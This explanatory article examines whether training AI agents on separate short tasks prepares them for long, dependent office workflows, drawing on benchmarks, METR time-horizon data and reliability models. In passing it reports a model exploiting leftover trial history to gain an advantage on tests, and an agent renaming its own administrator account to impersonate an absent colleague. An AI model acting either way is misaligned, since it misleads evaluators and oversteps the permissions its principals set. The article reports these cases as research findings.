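# Does training AI agents on separate tasks teach them to carry out long workflows?

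## What is the difference between training on separate tasks and training on a whole workflow?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by repeatedly calling tools, such as a search or a spreadsheet function, and reading the results. Developers train and test most agents on task banks, which are large collections of separate tasks that each start from a fresh state and receive their own grade. In much paid work, by contrast, each step depends on the last, mistakes remain until someone finds them, and a client or manager judges the finished product. Whether training on a task bank prepares an agent for such work is partly an empirical question, but it also depends on what each way of training rewards, which can be analyzed without experiments.

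To produce a quarterly revenue report, an agent has to collect figures from several regional files, reconcile the ones that disagree, build the report, have a colleague check it, and send it. Several recent collections of office tasks include similar work. *WorkRover* (2026), a project that builds training environments for office agents, describes a recorded run in which the agent verifies five regional revenue rows, builds a workbook with totals and growth rates, replaces an out-of-date access policy, and lists two unresolved problems in its final report. The hard office tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) may require an agent to reconcile several sources, leave real conflicts visible, update a record as well as the main document, and avoid forbidden side effects. *EvoCowork* (2026), another office benchmark, defines an end-to-end workflow as one business objective with several *dependent*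 deliverables. A bank of separate tasks removes that dependence, because it would split the quarterly report into five tasks that each start fresh instead of building on the agent's earlier work.

### How agents learn from a task bank

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, prompts and memory, retries failed calls, and controls what the model sees at each turn. The environment is the system in which the agent acts, with its files, applications and rules. A grader is the program or judge that decides whether the agent did the task. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stop, after which the training software normally resets the environment.

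Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment-building startups for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In a typical task they describe, the agent works in a copy of Excel and must turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000 to make. Most tasks are short. Even in *Tev* (2026), a collection of 1,170 training environments designed to be long, a frontier agent needs a median of 12.4 minutes per task, about six times the figure for the most time-consuming earlier collection.

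*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, recommends resetting the environment before every trial because leftover files distort the measurement. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Although this contaminates a test, reading what happened earlier is part of the job in an office.

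Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the model make its own attempts and makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, express both as increasing the average of w(s, a) · log π(a | s), where s is the situation so far, a is the action, π is the model's rule for choosing actions, and w is a weight. In SFT, the situations and actions both come from a teacher, and every weight is 1. In RL, both come from the model, and the weight is the "advantage", a number for how much better an attempt went than expected.

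A common way to compute the advantage is to let the model try the same task several times and compare the attempts with each other:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Here R_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the direction of learning. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

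Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, point out that this zero is exact, and they estimate how many groups of attempts a model may need before its first success. In their simplified task, the agent must take the right action H times in a row, each time with probability ε, and it makes K attempts per group. The expected number of groups until one success is at least ε^(−H)/K. With a 50 per cent chance at each step and eight attempts per group, that minimum is about 128 groups for a ten-step chain and about 131,000 for a twenty-step chain. The calculation holds the model fixed, whereas in practice a model also improves through other tasks on which it sometimes succeeds. Still, it helps explain why builders of task banks favour tasks of middling difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted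 a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A whole workflow that the model never finishes, and that gives a reward only on completion, falls below that minimum even if it is realistic.

### Two objectives

Both ways of training maximise an expected reward. They differ in what counts as one run. For a bank of N separate tasks the objective is

J_separate = (1/N) · Σ E[ R_i(run i) ], where each run i starts from a fresh state that the task's author prepared.

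For a workflow of N stages it is

Training on a whole workflow maximizes J_whole = E[ R(whole run) ], the expected reward for the whole run. Only stage 1 starts from a prepared state, and every later stage starts from whatever the agent left behind.

Robotics researchers drew a similar contrast before language-model agents existed. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) observed that standard RL assumes an agent can start afresh as often as needed, whereas a robot that cleans a house starts once and must continue from whatever state it has created. Typical training environments of that time reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) lists three conditions under which resets do no harm: someone can perform the reset, the conditions for it are known in advance, and rewards beyond the reset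 point do not matter. A video game meets all three, but the "collect the figures" stage of a quarterly report does not meet the last, because the figures are collected for use in later stages.

End-to-end training runs the model through the whole workflow and rewards it based on the final outcome. It still uses episodes, but each one ends when the whole job ends rather than after each stage. Training on separate stages and training end to end would have the same objective if the state at the start of each stage did not depend on the agent's earlier actions and the final reward were the average of the stage rewards, but real workflows meet neither condition.

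**Starting states.** In a task bank, the task "build the report" starts with a table that a task author has reconciled correctly, whereas in the workflow it starts with the agent's own table, which may count a region twice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a learner trained to imitate an expert, with error rate ε on the states the expert visits, can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. This is because one mistake can lead it into situations the expert never demonstrated, where it may make more. At a 1 per cent error rate over 20 steps, that is up to 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes. This is a worst case, but such drift does occur in language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*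 (2025) compared the runs used for training with agents' own runs and found that the mismatch grows as a run goes on.

RL removes much of this problem within an episode, since the model trains on states it reached itself, but the problem remains between episodes. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a script to fetch contacts and limited it to 130 records. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the hidden limit still in place. An agent trained only with resets would never have encountered a script it wrote in an earlier task.

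Training on a whole workflow can reward early choices that matter only in later stages. Suppose the agent collects the regional figures but does not note which file each one came from. A grader that checks only the numbers gives full marks. Two stages later, the figures for two regions conflict, and the agent cannot tell which is newer. Training on separate tasks does not reward the agent for keeping such notes. Under J_whole, the omission lowers the reward, so training can in principle correct it. However, a single reward at the end does not separate good steps from bad ones. In the standard group method, every step of a run receives the same advantage, so careful notes are penalized if the run later fails at the sending stage. Froger and colleagues chose a middle course for their own training method. The agent works through six tasks in a row, and each task earns credit for its own outcome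 and for the outcomes of the tasks after it.

**Some skills are needed only in long tasks.** An agent in a two-minute task has little to keep track of, few earlier errors to find and an obvious place to stop. In a workflow, it has to know which files it has already processed, notice that a total no longer matches, and recognise when the job is finished or stuck. For example, at step 139 of an expense claim in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test for agents that operate a desktop computer, the agent is opening an old claim to look up an employee number and a cost centre for the new one.

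*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, the figures cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes. They do suggest that when long runs fail, the agents often had the information they needed but did not check it. In one run described in the paper, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

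**What counts as done.** An agent that always gets four of the five stages right and always fails at reconciliation scores 80 per cent on the task bank and zero on the quarterly report. Small error rates can also do similar damage by compounding over many steps. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined existing desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks, and reported both the share of individual tasks that succeeded and the share of chains in which every task succeeded. The best result for whole chains was 31 per cent. Even the whole-chain score can be lenient, because when the researchers revealed the tasks one at a time, they graded each as soon as its turn ended, so an agent kept credit for work it later damaged.

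### Long horizon, long context, long memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers, distinguishes horizon, context length and long-term memory, which people often treat as the same thing. Horizon is the number of dependent steps a task requires. Context length is the amount of text a model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

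Long context, a long horizon and long-term memory can each occur without the others. Finding one clause in an 800-page contract needs a long context but only a very short horizon. The quarterly report can have a long horizon and still fit in a short context if the harness keeps replacing old history with summaries (called compaction) and the summaries keep what matters. An assistant that remembers from last month that the finance director wants figures in euros has long-term memory, even if its longest task is answering an email. So a larger context window or a database of notes is not by itself evidence that a model has learned to carry out long workflows.

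Horizon also differs from the length of an actual run. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Counting the steps in a long log therefore doesn't show whether the task was hard or the agent kept repeating itself without making progress.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a single score hides a good deal. Three measures are in common use. Pass@1 is the chance of success on a single attempt, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") the chance that all k succeed. If an agent ran a task m times and succeeded c times, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the usual estimates for that task are

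pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent is robust on a task to the extent that pass^k stays high as k grows.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. One agent had a pass@1 (the chance of solving a task in one attempt) of 34.4 per cent, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9 per cent and a pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) of 15.5 per cent. If it had had the same 34.4 per cent chance on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88 per cent and pass^5 about half of one per cent. The real numbers are much closer together, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. A workflow suffers if even one stage is a task the agent hardly ever solves, and an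 average over all tasks doesn't show whether it contains such a stage. Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task from the same clean start, so a high value doesn't show that the agent can complete five different stages in a row.

### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer is improvement on something the model did not train on. Claims that task-bank training "generalises" can refer to any of four things:

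| Transfer to | The agent trains on | The test is |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks, same environment | Some pivot tables in one spreadsheet program | Other pivot tables in that program |
| New environments | Tasks in the spreadsheet program | An accounting system with different tools and rules |
| Longer tasks of the same kind | Reconciling three files | Reconciling thirty |
| Joined tasks | Collecting, reconciling, building and sending, each from a clean start | The whole quarterly report |

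Evidence for one kind of generalisation is weak evidence for another. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with RL in a simulated web shop. Its score rose by 58 points on test tasks in that shop, but by an average of less than 5 points in four other environments. Both numbers measure generalisation to tasks outside the training set, so someone who saw only the larger one would badly overestimate how much the training helped in other environments.

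Transfer to joined tasks differs from the other kinds because the agent may have practised every stage and know every tool, so that only the connections between stages are new. It has a weaker and a stronger version. Froger and colleagues use the weaker one, placing ordinary tasks one after another in a single session. Files and history carry over, but no task depends on the previous one's output. In the stronger version, such as the quarterly report, each stage works on the output of the stage before it. An agent could cope well with the clutter of a long session and still fail at the report because a table it reconciled earlier is wrong.

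The distinction matters for forecasts of how soon AI systems will work unsupervised. Many of these start from a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of task agents complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Chen and colleagues accept this as a measured trend but decline to call it a law, partly because researchers dispute whether benchmark tasks represent messier deployments. The trend is a fair guide to autonomy if skill on separate tasks carries over to joined ones, but otherwise it overstates what agents can do in an office. Safety evaluations built from short tasks have the same uncertainty. They may overestimate how long an agent could pursue a harmful project unaided, and they may miss conduct that appears only during long tasks, such as renaming an administrator account to get around a missing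 colleague. Another risk is that if developers close the gap between short tasks and long workflows by training on whole workflows, agents could become much more autonomous while their scores on short tests barely change.

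## How far does making each step more reliable carry a long task?

A simple calculation suggests that training on separate tasks should help a great deal with long workflows. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and its chance at one step does not depend on what happened at the others, it gets h steps right in a row with probability p^h. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes them 90 per cent of the time. Solving for the number of steps that an agent completes with success rate s gives

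H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

H_0.5 is about 69 steps for the 99 per cent agent and about 693 for the 99.9 per cent agent. The two agents' reliability differs by only 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a task bank. But when p is close to 1, H_0.5 is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can carry a task about ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that scores on short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. To go from 64 steps to 128 at a 50 per cent success rate, a model has to raise p, its accuracy on each step, from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent. Doubling again to 256 steps takes less than another 0.3 points. So the length of task a model can complete may grow exponentially even as its gains per step shrink towards zero. On this argument, developers can get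 models to complete long workflows by continuing to reduce errors on single tasks.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that p is constant and independent throughout the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Applying the formula to a task bank also requires assuming that the agent is as accurate at a step in the middle of a workflow as it is at the same step from a fresh start.

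### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires only execution, to test whether a model stays accurate over many steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so a failure cannot come from bad planning or missing knowledge.

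The experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones that did equally well on the first step.

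This result supports half of the simple argument, because differences between models that a one-step test cannot detect do become large over a long task. But accuracy also falls as the run goes on, so nobody can measure p on the short test and extrapolate from it.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the length of the conversation, and part comes from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the models did worse than at turn 1, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the effect of length almost disappeared over 100 turns, but the effect of past errors, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning,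 did not. They suggest that self-conditioning happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the likeliest way, and a conversation full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

Self-conditioning violates the assumption that steps are independent, but this matters less for p^h than it might seem. The formula counts a run as failed at its first mistake, so the effect of that mistake on later steps cannot lower the score further. The early collapse of Qwen3-32B must therefore come from mistakes it made before its history contained any errors. Self-conditioning does harm in tasks that can survive an error, such as a report with a wrong figure in one table, because it makes another error more likely just when the agent needs to notice the previous one.

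By contrast, with reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to look for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. They also suggest that the models may benefit because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the conversation, so they approach each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that did not reason. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the models have learned something they can take into a long workflow, but if the deletion is responsible, the stability comes from the software that runs them.

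Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single response. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while the large model DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, managed no more than six. These models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably go further. The task is also much easier than office work, because each turn has one correct action and no tool returns anything unexpected. Sinha and colleagues consider improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

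### METR's time horizon

The trend in task length that METR publishes seems to show the p^h argument applying to more realistic tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. It therefore measures how demanding a task is in human working time, not how long the agent works (agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed) or how many dependent steps the task contains.

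Measured horizons rose quickly during 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite contained few tasks that the model could not do. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

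METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's summary of press reports on the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about twice as fast as the seven-month doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025. If agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task, their failure rate per hour of human work is halving every 3.6 months.

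METR treats the human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, tested how much these numbers depend on them. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. Individual horizons, such as "a working week", are less certain than this trend. A systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, and counting the humans' failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent.

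It is less certain that the trend describes ordinary work. METR's main suite consists of self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can score, and METR compares the agent with a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. The November update added some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons at 80 per cent success with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own internal work, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He obtained them by converting scores on a general capability index, and the companies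 do not measure work as METR does, so the ratios are rough. Still, conversion error alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical multi-hour task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A rising time horizon is therefore some evidence of skill at work whose steps depend on each other, but it doesn't show what produced that skill, since METR tests finished models and does not vary how developers train them.

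### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

A 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to how long a task an agent can do as reliably as an office would want. To estimate horizons at higher success rates, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed treating an agent's failures like radioactive decay. For each minute a task would take a human, the agent has the same small chance of failing for good. This is the p^h model with minutes in place of steps, and it makes the 50 per cent horizon a half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task.

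The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50 per cent horizon. The 90 per cent horizon should be about a seventh of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. An agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. Ord judged the ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.322, given the noise. The two horizons had also been doubling at nearly the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, as they would if the failure rate were simply falling from one model to the next.

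Later figures fit less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passes on METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. That is a ratio of 0.18, so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than its half-life implied, or, equivalently, better on long ones than its record on short tasks would suggest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reviews analyses that replaced the constant rate with a Weibull curve,

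S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of human length t, s sets the scale, and κ sets the shape. At κ = 1 the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. One such analysis, by Hamilton, put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which corresponds to an 80 per cent horizon between 0.15 and 0.28 of the 50 per cent one. GPT-5's ratio lies inside that range and Ord's 0.322 lies outside it. Zhao also quotes Ord's own change of mind in 2026: he now thinks that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

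Hamilton's κ for people was about 0.37, so their success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. Ord had noticed this in METR's original data, where people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20 per cent of the time on twelve-hour tasks. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on only 0.4 per cent of twelve-hour tasks. Ord gives this prediction as 6.25 per cent, which is the figure for six hours, so the correction strengthens his point.

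If the average failure rate falls as tasks go on, agents may be improving within each task, perhaps because they understand it better by then. But a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern without any such improvement, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with 99 per cent reliability per step, and half are hard, with 90 per cent. The failure rate is constant within each task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on 63 per cent of ten-step tasks. If the average failure rate were constant too, it would succeed on 39 per cent of twenty-step tasks, but it actually succeeds on 47 per cent, because most of the successes at that length come from easy tasks.

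METR's data suggest that the risk of failure per minute differs from task to task. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded at about a third in all six runs, failed at another third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of that length had carried the same risk per minute, fewer than one in ten would have produced the same result in all six runs.

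Zhao proves that a success curve that declines like METR's is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising failure rate within each task. Running each task several times helps distinguish these cases, because agreement between runs shows how much tasks differ. An anonymous paper that Zhao discusses corrected for those differences and found shape parameters above 1, which would mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, the opposite of the conclusion from the uncorrected curve.

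Even the correction assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if the task ended there. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, using an artificial task in which a program could check every step. He ran the same problems at two lengths and compared accuracy on the steps both versions shared. When he asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the shared steps was lower every time. Much of the loss came from the longer lists in the longer version's prompt, which accounted for about half of it on one model.

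A model may do a step correctly as a separate task but get it wrong in a long task because the prompt also contains forty other steps. Testing the step separately would not reveal this, however often it was repeated. The chance of getting a step right, p, then depends on the number of steps, h, from the first step onward. This is a bigger problem for the p^h argument than a failure rate that drifts during a run.

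### When each step uses the last answer

Zhao's effect also appeared when the steps were unrelated. In a workflow such as the quarterly report, the agent must also carry results forward. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, measured how much harder that makes a task. They joined school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard set, so that each answer became an input to the next problem. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and receives $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs $5 more. James then writes a letter with that number of pages to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to say how many pages he writes in a year. It receives credit only for the final answer, 1,040.

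Their main model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 82.79 per cent of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 per cent of two-problem chains and 56.8 per cent of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06 and 20.07 per cent. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this shortfall, since mixing easy and hard tasks raises long-task success above the simple prediction, as in the earlier example.

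Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor. If s_j is the probability that everything is correct up to and including step j, then

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1 and σ_1 = 1

Here p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ_j is the extra reliability that a model needs at position j, for example in keeping track of intermediate values. Independent errors would make every σ equal to 1. The measured results imply

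σ_2 = 0.3506 / (0.8279 × 0.8279) ≈ 0.51

σ_3 = 0.2007 / (0.8279 × 0.3506) ≈ 0.69

Even after a correct first answer, the model's chance of solving the second problem was about half of what its score on single problems would suggest. The same calculation gives about 0.40 for the fourth position and 0.64 for the fifth, so the values do not decline steadily with length. They also do not measure state tracking alone, because the phrase "ten times that answer" adds a multiplication that the original problem did not contain, and σ includes the effect of that extra step.

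The formula is useful because training can raise p, σ or both. Motwani and colleagues compared ways of training models with RL on the same kind of problem, with a reward only for the final answer. One group of models practised on single problems. Others practised only on five-problem chains, on a random mixture of lengths, or on a curriculum that began with single problems and added one more at each stage. The table gives the percentage of chains that each model solved.

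| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79 | 35.06 | 20.07 | 6.70 | 3.57 |
| Single problems | 83.24 | 39.42 | 18.37 | 2.95 | 2.08 |
| Single problems, as much computation as the curriculum | 86.80 | 37.14 | 21.43 | 6.70 | 3.87 |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.71 | 43.36 | 20.41 | 3.22 | 1.49 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.80 | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
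| Curriculum up to five | 85.97 | 58.51 | 36.39 | 18.77 | 9.82 |

Practice on single problems made the model better at single problems but helped little on chains. With the larger amount of computation, p rose by four points. If errors were independent, that should have added almost seven points on two-problem chains, but it added only two, and the implied σ_2 stayed at about 0.5. The gain in p still helped, but the model's weakness at connecting problems cut its value roughly in half by the second problem.

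The curriculum raised p by only three points, which alone would have brought accuracy on two-problem chains to about 38 per cent. Accuracy reached 58.51 per cent because σ_2 also rose, from about 0.51 to 0.79. Some of the benefit extended to chains longer than those in training. A model trained on chains of up to three problems solved 15.55 per cent of four-problem chains, up from 6.70 per cent. Motwani and colleagues also gave models up to 128 attempts at chains of six to eight problems, again longer than any in training. The curriculum model still solved clearly more of them than the untrained one, which suggests that training taught it something new rather than only making existing successes more frequent.

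Including long chains in training did not by itself improve performance on them. The model that practised only on five-problem chains improved at length two but got worse at length five, and the random mixture lowered performance at every length. Motwani and colleagues attribute the poor result of practising only on long chains to how rarely the model solved them. With p at 85.97 per cent, a model that solved each problem independently would complete p^5, or 47 per cent, of five-problem chains, but the model trained with the curriculum solved fewer than 10 per cent.

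The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that performance on long tasks must improve in proportion to the reliability of each step. It is uncertain how far the result applies to current agents. Motwani and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and with a model from another family, and the curriculum again improved performance. But all of these models are very small by present standards, and a frontier model that reasons at length probably has a σ much closer to 1 on school mathematics. The models also worked within a single response, without calling tools, changing files or having an environment that could reveal their errors.

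### Recovering from errors

An agent at work in a real environment often can find its own errors, and then p^h may be too pessimistic. Suppose that it notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do harm. The reliability that matters for the whole task is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without error. If it also catches and repairs 90 per cent of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9 per cent and its chance of completing the task rises to 90 per cent. Making a tenth as many mistakes in the first place would have the same effect. The calculation assumes that repairs introduce no new errors and that mistakes can be reversed. An agent can correct a total in a workbook, but it can't undo sending the wrong workbook to a client.

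A constant failure rate is weak evidence for Ord's inference that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. An agent that promptly repaired the same share of its errors throughout a task would also have a constant failure rate, though a lower one. We can therefore learn little about recovery from the shape of METR's curve. People's success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, which might reflect better recovery or, as Ord notes, merely a mixture of more and less able people.

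A task-bank score already includes some recovery, because an agent that mistypes a formula and fixes it before the episode ends receives full marks, and RL rewards the correction. The score doesn't include recovery from errors left by an earlier stage. An agent that always receives correctly reconciled tables has no chance to learn to check them for errors, so its r for inherited mistakes could be close to zero even when its p is high.

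In 31 per cent of the failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent, a tool or a checker flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or a policy, and an agent that restarted from the same plan would have repeated the mistake. Estimating r would also require counting the errors that agents repaired in successful runs.

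## Do models trained on short tasks succeed on longer ones of the same kind?

Two experiments on the same small model gave opposite results on whether training on short tasks carries over to longer ones. After RL on puzzles, the model solved longer puzzles than any it had practised on. After SFT on four-step table workflows, it completed every four-step test but none of the sixteen-step tests. Longer tasks of the same kind, such as reconciling thirty regional files instead of three, only require applying the same tools and rules more often. A model that can't do this has little chance with a quarterly report, in which the stages also differ.

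### Puzzles that differ only in length

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which the number of actions changes but the rules and the kind of reasoning each decision needs stay the same. In Sudoku, they set the length by choosing how many cells start empty. They also used Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player moves vehicles to let one car out of a traffic jam, and a simulated web shop. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the research, they mainly used Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, and checked their results on a 4-billion-parameter model.

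With RL, the model improved steadily on short versions, but on longer ones training became unstable and performance eventually collapsed. The reasoning behind each move had not become harder, so Kim and colleagues concluded that length itself is an obstacle to training. They blame two weaknesses of a single final reward. On long tasks, success becomes too rare to learn from, and a failed attempt also counts against its correct moves. If a model makes 98 per cent of its moves correctly, a failed attempt of 50 moves contains one or two mistakes on average, and the other 48 or so receive the same penalty. Training then discourages correct moves, which could produce more failures and more misplaced penalties.

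Kim and colleagues then reduced the number of decisions without shrinking the puzzles. With macro actions, the model can make several moves in one turn, so a 30-cell puzzle takes ten turns if it fills three cells at a time. With subgoals, the model works on one part of the solution at a time, such as a three-by-three box, and can earn a reward for each. Both changes stabilised training and improved results on long tasks. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that macro actions worked better when the model chose how many moves to combine than when the number was fixed. When Kim and colleagues lengthened the horizon again during training, the model eventually collapsed, as labindex reports. These results are good evidence that the number of decisions caused the trouble, since the model has to fill every cell correctly either way.

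Matching the difficulty of puzzles to the model's ability can also make rewards less scarce. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles presented as images, and keeps selecting puzzles at the edge of what the model can solve. The model's accuracy on the hardest group of puzzles rose from near zero to 21.9 per cent, well above what ordinary RL achieved.

Kim and colleagues found that models trained with reduced horizons also did better on longer versions of the tasks than those used in training. In a summary for general readers that accompanies *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, they write that agents trained on shorter tasks were "often able to handle longer, harder tasks". According to WisPaper, for example, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

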